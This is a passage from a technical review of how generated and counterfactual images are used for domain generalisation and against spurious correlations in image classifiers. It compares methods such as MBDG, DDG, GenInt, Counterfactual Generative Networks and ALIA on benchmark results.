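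On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.9 points for ERM and 0.4 for MBDG. Much of MBDG's benefit may therefore come from avoiding bad runs. MUNIT learned to vary the colour and brightness of the tissue in this dataset. When Robey and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced MUNIT with standard changes of colour, contrast or geometry, accuracy was still high, though it was highest with MUNIT.

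The coloured digits break the theory's assumptions, because their colour depends on the label. They are also the most informative test, since Robey and colleagues tried several variants of the method on them. Because some labels are flipped, a classifier that relies on shape alone can be at most 75% accurate. Each column in the table is for one domain held out of training, identified by how often colour agrees with the label.

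| Training | 90% agreement | 80% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% |
| ERM with labelled generated images | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% |
| Generated images and a fixed penalty | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% |
| MBDG with labelled generated images | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% |
| MBDG | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% |

Training on recoloured digits was not enough to stop the network from relying on colour. The network may have learned to tell real images from generated ones. When the 10% domain is hidden, colour is still a better cue than shape in the real training images, so a network that used colour for real images and shape for generated ones would have a lower loss than one that always used shape. It would then use colour on the test images, which are real. The constraint prevents this because it directly compares the predictions for a real image and its generated version.

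The table is weaker evidence for the dual step. Robey and colleagues attribute MBDG's lead over the fixed penalty to the automatic adjustment of λ, but the fixed-penalty variant also trained on labelled generated images, which MBDG did not. Adding such images to MBDG cut its accuracy in the last column by 30 points. The extra loss terms may have weakened the constraint's effect.

### Learning the codes together with the classifier

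MBDG learns its transformation first and then keeps it fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, learn everything at once. Their method, DDG, has a content encoder s, which also feeds the classifier, a variation encoder v and a decoder D. It minimises the classification loss subject to

d(x, D(s(x), v(x′))) ≤ γ

for random pairs of training images x and x′, where d is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The decoder combines the content of x with the variation of x′, and the result has to stay close to x. Training again alternates primal and dual steps. An optional version also trains the classifier on the combined images, with the label of x. DDG doesn't need to know which domain an image came from, whereas MBDG needs this to train MUNIT.

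Taken literally, the constraint discourages the decoder from using the variation code v. If γ were zero, the decoder would have to reproduce x whichever image supplied v, so it would have to ignore v, and the content code would have to store the whole picture, including the background. Changing v can visibly change the image only if γ is above zero. For the augmented version and the pictures in the paper, Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate generator and add a discriminator and a requirement that swapping two images' variation codes twice restores the originals. Their examples show dogs with new coats and new backgrounds.

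MUNIT is trained before the classifier, so a developer can inspect its images first and discard a model that turns one class into another. DDG trains its image generator and classifier together, so the images change throughout training. Its classification loss also trains the content encoder to keep anything that predicts the label, so on digits whose colour predicts the label, the content code could include colour. None of the four main benchmarks for DDG contains a spurious correlation that strong.

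| Dataset | ERM | DDG | DDG with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| PACS | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| VLCS | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

Zhang and colleagues chose settings using the test domain, so these scores are not comparable with MBDG's. DDG's gains in their own experiments are modest, and on VLCS an older method that aligns features across domains scored 80.2%, beating DDG without using generated images. On Camelyon17, ERM reached 95.6%, which is higher than MBDG's 94.8%, although Zhang and colleagues trained on four hospitals instead of three, used a different network, and averaged results with each of the five hospitals as the test domain in turn. ERM's 73.3% in the WILDS set-up is evidently not the limit of ordinary training on this task, and part of MBDG's 21-point gain reflects a weak baseline.

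### Images between and beyond the training domains

A transformation between known domains can only produce styles close to those in the classifier's training data. Two methods from 2020 train the generator to produce styles that differ more from those. In *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (2020), a network alters training images so that a label classifier still recognises the object while a domain classifier can't tell which domain the image came from.

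*Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measures novelty by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one collection of images onto another. The distance between two images depends on how much their features differ in a network trained to recognise domains. The generator is trained to maximise the distance between its output and the training domains, and between the new domains it creates. Two further losses are meant to protect the content. One trains the generator to turn each new image back into the original, and the other trains it to produce images that a previously trained classifier gives the original label. That classifier can pass on its own shortcuts, as in the label-preserving search of Yang and colleagues.

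The method raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 78.1% on four digit datasets and from 79.5% to 82.8% on PACS, with a smaller network than DomainBed uses. Zhou and colleagues also found that a generator that only converts images between training domains helped little.

Diffusion models changed that result. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) use Stable Diffusion v1.4, without further training, to redraw every image in the style of each training domain. The prompt names the class and the style, as in "a cat in painting style". For domains without a description, such as hospitals, a variant mixes each image with one of the same class from another domain. With three training domains and one new image per style, the training set becomes four times as large. For DomainNet this meant over four million generated images, so they could do only one run,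 with default settings.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | With generated images | Also told the test style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, still performs better on OfficeHome unless the prompts describe the test domain. Describing it means dropping the assumption that the test domain is unknown.

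On PACS, redrawing images in the styles of other domains beat every variant that stayed within one domain, so the gain does not come only from having more images. The diffusion model also adds knowledge from outside the benchmark, which probably explains why converting between training domains helped here but not in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Their generator was trained only on the training domains, while Stable Diffusion was trained on web images that surely include sketches and cartoons, so its training data covered the hidden domain even though the classifier's did not.

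More recent work also trains the prompts. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) raised average accuracy on VLCS from 63.82% to 73.37%. It trains on a single real domain, which is harder than training on three, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) adds features from inside a diffusion model to the classifier's own, without generating any images. In its experiments, these features helped more than features from other kinds of network on all five standard datasets.

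### Do these methods beat well-tuned ordinary training?

The main objection to research on domain generalisation is that ERM does about as well as specialised methods when researchers tune both with equal care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to test this. When they chose settings using the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets and the best of eight alternatives averaged 67.2%. Their ERM also beat the best published results on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and rotated digits. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this work that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

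Some recent results still fit that pattern. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points over its baselines on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when the pretrained network stays frozen. But when the whole network is trained and photographs are the hidden domain in PACS, the new method scores 95.0% and ERM scores 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, though, so any method had little room to outperform the others.

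ERM's reported score also varies between papers. For PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8% and a newer method, SAGM, at 86.4%. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses an older ERM figure of 85.5%. SAGM's improvement over ERM is therefore either 2.6 or 0.9 points, depending on the baseline figure.

None of the eight alternatives in the 2020 study used a generative model, so the study doesn't test generated images directly. Its ERM baseline did include random crops, colour changes and conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard such augmentation as a way to remove features, and suggest that it should help when it happens to cancel the spurious correlations that vary between domains. The baseline's strong performance therefore gives some support to changing the images. It is harder to tell whether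 a learned generator adds anything to these simple changes, though it seems to on PACS.

| Method | How settings were chosen | ERM | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Training domains | 79.5% | 82.8% | 3.3 |
| Hemati and colleagues | Training domains | 85.5% | 88.5% | 3.0 |
| Hemati and colleagues | Leaving out each training domain | 83.0% | 86.8% | 3.8 |
| MBDG | Leaving out each training domain | 83.0% | 85.6% | 2.6 |
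| DDG with generated images | Test domain | 87.2% | 89.3% | 2.1 |

All five gains exceed the one-point limit that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for gains averaged over their datasets. In the third and fourth rows, which share a baseline and a selection rule, the diffusion model beats MUNIT by 1.2 points, helped by its outside data. But each result comes from the method's own inventors, and no independent group has compared these methods side by side, as DomainBed did for the others. PACS also suits these methods unusually well because its domains differ in drawing style, the property that image generators vary most easily. The gains from generated images were smaller on OfficeHome (1.7 points) and DomainNet (2.2 points).

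Ordinary training has improved as well. *What's in a Latent?* mentions ERM++, which changes how ERM uses its data, SWAD, which averages the network's weights, and MIRO, which keeps the network close to a pretrained model. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) reports beating earlier methods on five datasets by changing the network's architecture. A fair test of a generator today would add its images to one of these stronger methods. How to choose settings is also unresolved. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 540 training runs to compare ways of choosing which saved version of a network to keep.

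Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the datasets. They point out that the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier would be to collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest differences between hospitals or cities as more realistic tests, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that large losses of accuracy persist on the natural shifts in WILDS. The evidence for learned transformations is weakest on such shifts. MBDG gained one point on FMoW, and its large gain on Camelyon17 was over a baseline that varied widely from run to run.

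## Counterfactual and steered images against spurious correlations

A generator trained on photographs of cows in pastures mostly generates cows in pastures, so adding its images to a classifier's training set gives the classifier more examples of the same spurious correlation. Domain generalisation methods avoid this by using several domains in which the nuisance, here the background, differs. A developer with a single biased dataset has to change the nuisance deliberately so that it no longer depends on the label.

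*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains a diffusion model on biased data and uses it to generate images that follow the bias even more closely than the data do. It then trains a helper model on these images to capture the bias that the final classifier should avoid.

### The causal argument

Mao and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. An unobserved cause C, such as the habits of photographers, influences both the nuisance Z and the label Y. The nuisance and the object's own features F together determine the image X. X also influences Y, because the label describes what the image shows. For example, photographs of ladles often include a hand, although the hand does not make the object a ladle. A classifier can still use the hand to predict the label, through the path from X back through Z and C to Y.

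An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes every arrow into it. If a coin toss decides the background, C no longer affects it, and only the object links the image to the label. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of label y when someone sets the image to x, whereas P(y | x) is the probability observed in the collected data. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass, and a photograph shows an animal, too blurred to recognise, on grass. The probability of "cow" is 0.9 in the collected data, but 0.5 if a coin toss decides the backgrounds.

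A counterfactual shows what a particular image would look like with something changed, such as the same cow on sand. To generate it, a developer keeps the generator's noise fixed and changes only the background input.

### Steering BigGAN

Mao and colleagues apply the argument to BigGAN in a method called GenInt. To make each image, they choose a class, draw random noise, pick one of the top 60 GANSpace directions, and move the generator's features along it by a random amount. The range of amounts depends on the direction but is the same for every class. It runs from −3 to 3 for the first direction and from −12 to 12 for the fortieth. They set these ranges by eye, inspecting images from only some of the classes.

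Steering is weaker than a true intervention. BigGAN draws its noise from the same distribution for every class, so the noise is already independent of the label. The correlation between background and label arises inside the generator, which can turn the same noise into grass for a cow and sand for a camel. Steering widens the range of backgrounds, but each image still starts from one typical of its class. Suppose every cow image has a greenness of 1 and every camel image −1, and steering adds a number drawn uniformly between −3 and 3. Guessing "cow" whenever the greenness is positive is then right 67% of the time, compared with 100% without steering and 50% after a true intervention. If steering adds a number between −9 and 9 instead, the guess is right 56% of the time.

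Mao and colleagues measured the remaining correlation. They trained a network to recover the amount of steering from steered images and applied it to real photographs. A second network then tried to predict each photograph's class from the recovered amounts alone. On ImageNet, its accuracy was up to eight times chance, and on steered images the correlation disappeared. Mao and colleagues call the ImageNet figure a lower bound because BigGAN captures only some nuisances. But the figure could also be too high, since a network trained on generated images may respond to the object itself in real photographs.

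### What the causal bound assumes

Steering some nuisances leaves others correlated with the label, so the exact value of P(y | do(x)) remains unknown. Mao and colleagues bound it instead. For a steering strategy z,

P(x, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y | z) + 1 − P(x | z).

The interval has width 1 − P(x | z), so a strategy that makes the image x more probable narrows it. For example, if P(y | x) is 0.9, raising P(x | z) from 0.2 to 0.6 narrows the interval from 0.18–0.98 to 0.54–0.94. For linear models with Gaussian variables, steering even some of the nuisances provably reveals the exact effect. If a steering step raises x by 2 and y by 6, the effect of x on y is 3 per unit, regardless of the hidden cause.

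The bound gives little assurance for real images. Any particular photograph has a probability of almost zero, so the interval runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The proof that a higher P(x | z) is better also assumes that, for a given image, knowing how it was steered gives no further information about the label. The graph does not guarantee this while other nuisances remain correlated with the label. For example, learning that steering darkened a dark picture makes a night scene less likely, which changes the probabilities of the labels if night is still correlated with certain classes.

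Mao and colleagues choose their settings by estimating P(x | z) from how closely the generated images resemble ImageNet's validation photographs in a classifier's features. This estimate favors settings whose images cover more of the validation set, but the validation photographs contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. It does not measure whether the nuisance has become independent of the label.

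### Results with steered images

ObjectNet is a test set of photographs whose backgrounds, viewpoints and contexts are not correlated with the objects they show. Mao and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, with or without generated images, and tested them on the 113 classes the two datasets share. "Extra" in the table means training also used random rotations and colour changes.

| Training images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, extra | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, extra |
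|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.48% | 24.42% | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| Mixup | 19.12% | 24.05% | 34.27% | 38.61% |
| Plain BigGAN samples added | 20.63% | 23.72% | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| Steered samples added | 22.07% | 25.71% | 34.47% | 39.21% |
| Steered samples and restyled photographs added | 22.34% | 27.03% | 34.69% | 39.38% |

For ResNet-152 without the extra changes, steering raises accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for unsteered samples and 4.3 for mixup, which needs no generator. Some of these gains may come from longer training, since Mao and colleagues trained every ResNet-152 except the baseline for another 40 passes through the data. The results with the extra changes are better evidence for steering, because unsteered samples lower ResNet-152's accuracy by about a point while steered ones raise it by 1.8. The paper also reports a gain of over nine points on the published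 ObjectNet benchmark, from 30.00% to 39.38%, but 7.4 of those points come from the rotations and colour changes.

The gains are modest partly because real photographs still dominate the training. Steered images have a weight of 0.05 in the loss for ResNet-18 and 0.2 for ResNet-152, compared with 1 for real images. If the background matched the label in 90% of real images and 50% of steered ones, the weighted share of matches would fall only to 88% for ResNet-18 and 83% for ResNet-152. Mao and colleagues therefore also restyled real photographs to resemble steered images, as the last row of the table shows. They first tried inverting the photographs into BigGAN's latent space, but the codes did not reproduce them well enough.

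On the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, steering helped much more than plain sampling. Steered images reduced the error, measured relative to an older network whose score is 100, from 87.2 to 74.7 for ResNet-18 and from 69.3 to 61.7 for ResNet-152. Plain samples reduced it by less than a point for either network. But the plain samples used a truncation of 0.2 and the steered ones 1.0. Truncation limits how extreme the generator's input noise can be, so the steered images would have been more varied even without steering. For ResNet-18, the largest gains were on pixelated images (from 85.5 to 59.8) and on impulse noise (from 93.0 to 67.3). Neither corruption has much to do with backgrounds or viewpoints, so the causal argument does not obviously explain these gains.

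Mao and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 classifiers only on BigGAN images and tested them on ImageNet photographs. At a truncation of 1.0, classifiers trained on plain samples reached 39.07% accuracy, and those trained on steered samples reached 45.06%. The best truncation for plain samples, 1.5, gave 42.65%, so looser truncation doesn't explain all of the gain from steering. Because ImageNet's test photographs share the biases of its training set, this result is better evidence about the value of variety than about spurious correlations.

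Their experiment with coloured digits tests the causal argument directly. In training, each digit had two background colours of its own, but in the test the colours no longer indicated the digit. Ordinary training gave 8.3% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 18.5% and plain samples from a conditional VAE 11.3%. Steering the same VAE produced colours that were absent from the training data and raised accuracy to 29.6%. The principle holds in this test, but the classifier still gets 70% of the digits wrong and is far from relying on shape.

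### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give each factor its own generator instead of looking for directions in a shared one. Their counterfactual generative network (CGN) has three parts, each with its own noise and class label:

- The shape network outputs a mask m, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere.
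- The texture network outputs an image f filled with the object's surface.
- The background network outputs a scene b without the object.

A fixed formula, the composer, combines them pixel by pixel:

x = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

For example, with m = 0.9, f = 200 and b = 50, the pixel's brightness is 185. The composer has no trainable parameters, so it can't mix the factors again the way the later layers of Liang and colleagues' decoder did. A developer can request the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion such combinations.

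For ImageNet, all three networks start as copies of a pretrained BigGAN. In training they receive the same noise and label as a fourth, frozen BigGAN, and four losses separate their roles:

1. The reconstruction loss requires the combined image to match the frozen BigGAN's image, both in its pixels and in the features of a pretrained classifier.
2. The shape loss adds up −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) over the pixels, which is 1 at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 0 or 1, so it pushes the mask towards clear decisions. A further term keeps the object between 10% and 90% of the picture.
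3. The texture loss takes 36 small patches from where the mask is highest, arranges them in a grid and requires f to resemble the grid. This fills the whole picture with the object's surface.
4. The background loss uses a pretrained network that detects the most prominent object in a picture. It penalises any object detected in b, and over training the object shrinks and disappears.

The losses reduce realism, which Sauer and Geiger measure with the Inception score. The score is higher when a classifier assigns confident labels to the images and the labels vary between images. BigGAN scores 202.9 and the full CGN 130.2. Without the texture loss the score rises to 198.4, but only because the mask then covers 90% of the picture and the texture network reproduces BigGAN's image.

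The classifier also has a separate head for each of shape, texture and background, all fed by a shared ResNet-50. On a generated image, each head learns to predict the label given to its factor. If the image combines an ostrich's shape with a strawberry's texture, the shape head is trained to output "ostrich" and the texture head "strawberry". This avoids having to decide which factor determines the true label, which is hard for classes that differ mainly in texture. On real photographs, training and testing use the average of the three heads, so the background still affects the prediction.

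### Digits and ImageNet backgrounds

Sauer and Geiger trained the CGN from scratch for the digits and labelled each generated image by its shape alone. In coloured MNIST, as in Gowal and colleagues' version, the digit's colour indicates the class only in training. Double-coloured MNIST adds a background colour that also indicates the class only in training, and Wildlife MNIST uses striped and veined textures instead of colours.

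| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plain GAN samples added | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| CGN images added | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

These results support the causal argument much more strongly than the ObjectNet results do. On the two harder sets, accuracy stays at about chance with plain GAN samples and rises above 85% with independent combinations. The CGN has an advantage in the comparison with invariant risk minimisation, because Sauer and Geiger build in the assumption that shape determines the label, whereas invariant risk minimisation must learn this from differences between environments.

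On ImageNet, a classifier's dependence on the background was measured by placing objects on new backgrounds. The background gap is the difference between the classifier's accuracy when the backgrounds come from the object's own class and its accuracy when they are random.

| Training | Original images | Background from the same class | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
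| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Real objects on random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The gap falls by 4.0 points, but 2.8 of them come from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. The classifier in the last row has almost no gap but is the least accurate of the three. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, CGN images lower accuracy from 76.13% to 73.98%.

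Sauer and Geiger note that the composer requires a clear division between object and background, which crowded scenes and medical images lack. It also requires the causal structure to be known in advance. In photographs of very small objects, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture still contains a lot of background.

### What two replications found

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, started from the published code and generator weights. The original paper describes training the digit classifiers on real and generated images together, but the code uses only generated ones, so each group tried both methods.

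| Generator | Classifier's training images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | Real and generated | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Published weights (Bagad and colleagues) | Generated | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Published weights (Bagad and colleagues) | Real and generated | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Published weights (Ankit and colleagues) | Generated | 92.7% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
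| Published weights (Ankit and colleagues) | Real and generated | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Retrained (Ankit and colleagues) | Generated | 43.9% | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| Retrained (Ankit and colleagues) | Real and generated | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

Most of the digit results hold with the published weights. The exception is Wildlife MNIST with real images included, where the two groups' results differ by over 25 points, so details of the classifier's training evidently matter.

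Retraining the generator is less reliable. Bagad and colleagues found that the masks of some digits collapsed into a black disc with a white border, and that classifiers did worse when more masks collapsed. They added a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the image, which raised average accuracy on coloured digits to 89.8%. Ankit and colleagues tried a loss based on structural similarity between images. It raised accuracy on Wildlife MNIST from 61.9% to 77.6% but lowered it on coloured digits from 61.1% to 44.8%.

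Neither group had the resources to train classifiers on the full ImageNet, so they used a version with about 35,000 training images. Bagad and colleagues found a background gap of 4.9 points and the expected differences between the heads, but they compared this gap with Sauer and Geiger's 7.3 for full ImageNet rather than with a baseline trained on the small version. Ankit and colleagues found a gap of 1.7 with CGN images and 1.3 without, and almost no change in the shape head's preference for shape. Their classifiers were under 20% accurate on the nine classes of the background test, and the one trained with CGN images scored 11% on ordinary test photographs, compared with 73% for the baseline. These figures suggest that training failed, so the results are little evidence for or against the method. The evidence for the claim about ImageNet backgrounds therefore still comes mainly from the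 original experiment.

Bagad and colleagues also tested the ImageNet classifier on other distribution shifts. It was less accurate than an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 on sketches (11.8% against 24.1%), restyled photographs (17.2% against 19.2%) and naturally difficult photographs (1.4% against 3.4%). Fine-tuning on so few images probably caused much of this drop, since accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.6% to 56.8%.

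### Worst-group accuracy in later work

Recent studies usually divide the test images into groups by label and spurious attribute and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. Its training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land. In CelebA the label is blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In MetaShift the labels are cats and dogs, and the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

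In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) change the backgrounds of real photographs. One pretrained network locates the object, another outlines it, and the diffusion model FLUX repaints everything else from a text prompt. They then paste the original object back, which protects the label better than generating a new object would. Using two land prompts and two water prompts per bird increases the number of images of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 2,200. Before training the classifier, they train its encoder to give the same bird similar features on different backgrounds.

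In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) address the harder case in which the spurious attribute is unlabelled. They group the images of each class by their CLIP features and fine-tune Stable Diffusion with a new word for each group. They then generate new images for each group in inverse proportion to its size. Finally, they retrain the classifier's last layer on a generated set with equal numbers from every group.

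Other methods use the known groups. *DDB: Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) combines the part of an image that determines its label with elements from other classes, and uses an ordinary classifier's predictions to discard failed images. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes generators on clusters within each group, trains the classifier on a balanced set of generated images, and then fine-tunes it on real images.

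The table compares these methods with three that generate no images. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a balanced set of real images, and DISC looks for unstable visual concepts without using group labels. Yadav and colleagues report the figures for their own method, and Luo and colleagues list the rest.

| Method | Generated images | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
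|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| DISC | No | No | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Group DRO | No | Yes | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
| DFR | No | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Basu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% | – |
| Parast and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% | – |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 92.5% | – | 81.7% |

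When group labels are available, generated images add little on Waterbirds, and DFR and Group DRO do better than generated images on CelebA. Generated images help most on MetaShift and when there are no group labels. Basu and colleagues report that their methods overtake Group DRO as the bias becomes more severe, which makes sense because reweighting can only repeat the few rare images in the training set.

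Small differences in the table mean little. The rarest Waterbirds group has 642 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points at 90% accuracy, and CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men. Results for the same method also vary between papers. Yadav and colleagues list the method of Parast and colleagues at 88.4% on Waterbirds, 4.6 points below Luo and colleagues' figure.

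Luo and colleagues provide the best recent test of whether ordinary samples are enough. They trained classifiers on the original images, then added equal numbers of either ordinary Stable Diffusion images or their targeted ones, without retraining the last layer.

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Plain samples added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
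| Targeted samples added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |

Plain samples had almost no effect or did harm, as expected from the causal argument, while targeted ones added four to six points. Most of the method's total gain comes from retraining the last layer on a balanced generated set. That step alone, with no generated images in the main training, reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA at the best of three set sizes. Luo and colleagues compare the CelebA result with 62.8% for a balanced set of real images, but they left out DFR's usual repeated sampling, and DFR's published result is 88.3%. Their full method also lowers average accuracy on CelebA from 95.5% to 90.1%.

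Yadav and colleagues' results also depend heavily on how the classifier uses the images. Without the step that matches features across backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.5% to 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for Group DRO without generated images. Using a single learning rate for all layers lowers it further, to 85.8%.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses "counterfactual" to mean an image changed just enough to alter a classifier's prediction while remaining realistic. Training on such images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% over standard training.

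*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tested generators trained only on biased data. It resampled a collection of chest X-rays so that a patient's sex strongly predicted fluid around the lungs, trained three generators on the biased sample, and used each to rebalance the classifier's training set. Adding the generated images improved the classifier's performance on the original, unbiased test set, whether the images were new X-rays or altered versions of existing ones.

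## Text-to-image diffusion models as a source of training shifts

If a generator was trained only on biased photographs, the developer has to steer it towards combinations missing from those photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on about two billion captioned web images, which probably include many of those combinations, and a user can request them in words. The prompt "a cow on a beach" replaces the nuisance code δ, so the developer doesn't have to train a new generator or search for latent directions.

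Prompts cover far more kinds of variation than StyleGAN's fine styles or a MUNIT model of snow, but it is less certain that they change only one factor. The prompt influences the whole picture, so the cow on the beach may also differ in breed, posture and distance from the camera. Models built for editing also make unintended changes. *SAEdit* (2025) compares edits such as adding a smile or ageing a face, and finds that FLUX.1 Kontext distorts the subject's proportions, often by enlarging the head. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) reports that the same model sometimes makes the opposite error and returns the photograph unchanged.

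### Editing a photograph with words

A common editing method, SDEdit, adds noise to a photograph and then denoises it under a new prompt. If x₀ is the photograph (in practice, its compressed version), denoising starts from

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t rises to its maximum T. The user chooses a strength s between 0 and 1, which sets t = sT. A low strength gives an image close to the original, while a high one leaves most of the picture to the prompt.

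The noise covers the object as well as the background, so a strength high enough to turn a forest into a lake also erases the markings that distinguish one bird species from another. The generator then has to redraw them from what it learned in training. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) settled on a strength of 0.9 for everyday objects. For bird species and aircraft models, they used only 0.1 unless they had fine-tuned the generator, because stronger edits often showed the wrong species or no recognisable one.

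InstructPix2Pix edits an image according to a written instruction, such as "put the animals in the forest". It was trained on pairs of images, each pair with the instruction that turns the first image into the second.

### ALIA, from captions to training images

ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation) automates the choice of prompts. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, describe these steps:

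1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes every training image. The captions need not name the right species, since they only have to describe the setting.
2. GPT-4 reads 200 randomly chosen captions and condenses them into fewer than ten descriptions that don't mention the class, such as "walking on a dirt trail with twigs and branches".
3. Stable Diffusion v1.5 edits the training images to match each description, with the class name added to the prompt. The developer sets the edit strength by inspecting sample images.
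4. Two filters remove failed edits.
5. The classifier trains on the original images and a random sample of the remaining edits.

The descriptions come from existing photographs, so ALIA mostly applies settings seen with one class to other classes instead of producing new settings. If only cattle stand near water in the training set, the edits also put zebras near water.

Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on a subset of iWildCam and on CUB. The iWildCam subset has about 6,000 training images from camera traps, in seven classes, and its test images come from two new locations. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species and has no deliberate distribution shift. Every method added the same number of images to the training set.

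| Images added to the training set | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| RandAugment (random standard changes) | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Generated from text alone | 75.6% | 70.6% |
| ALIA | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| More real photographs | 74.1% | 73.8% |

ALIA's lead over real photographs on iWildCam is not very surprising, because ALIA took its descriptions from empty photographs of the test locations, while the extra real photographs came from other locations. The result shows, for only two locations, that describing where a classifier will be used can help it more than adding 2,000 labelled photographs from elsewhere.

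The first version of the paper was more favourable to ALIA. After a user found a bug in how the code saved trained models, Dunlap and colleagues announced that standard augmentation now beat ALIA on CUB. On a dataset of aircraft, images generated from text alone also beat ALIA when one of the classifiers was used. Citing various issues with the aircraft dataset, they replaced it with a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water. ALIA reached 71.4% class-balanced accuracy on this dataset, about seven points above other augmentation methods but below the result with real counterexamples.

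### What the filters discard

The first filter uses CLIP to remove edited images that no longer show the right kind of subject. For CUB, it keeps an image only if "a photo of a bird" matches it better than descriptions such as "a photo of a scene". This removes images that no longer look like birds, but it misses edits that change the species, such as a sparrow turned into a finch.

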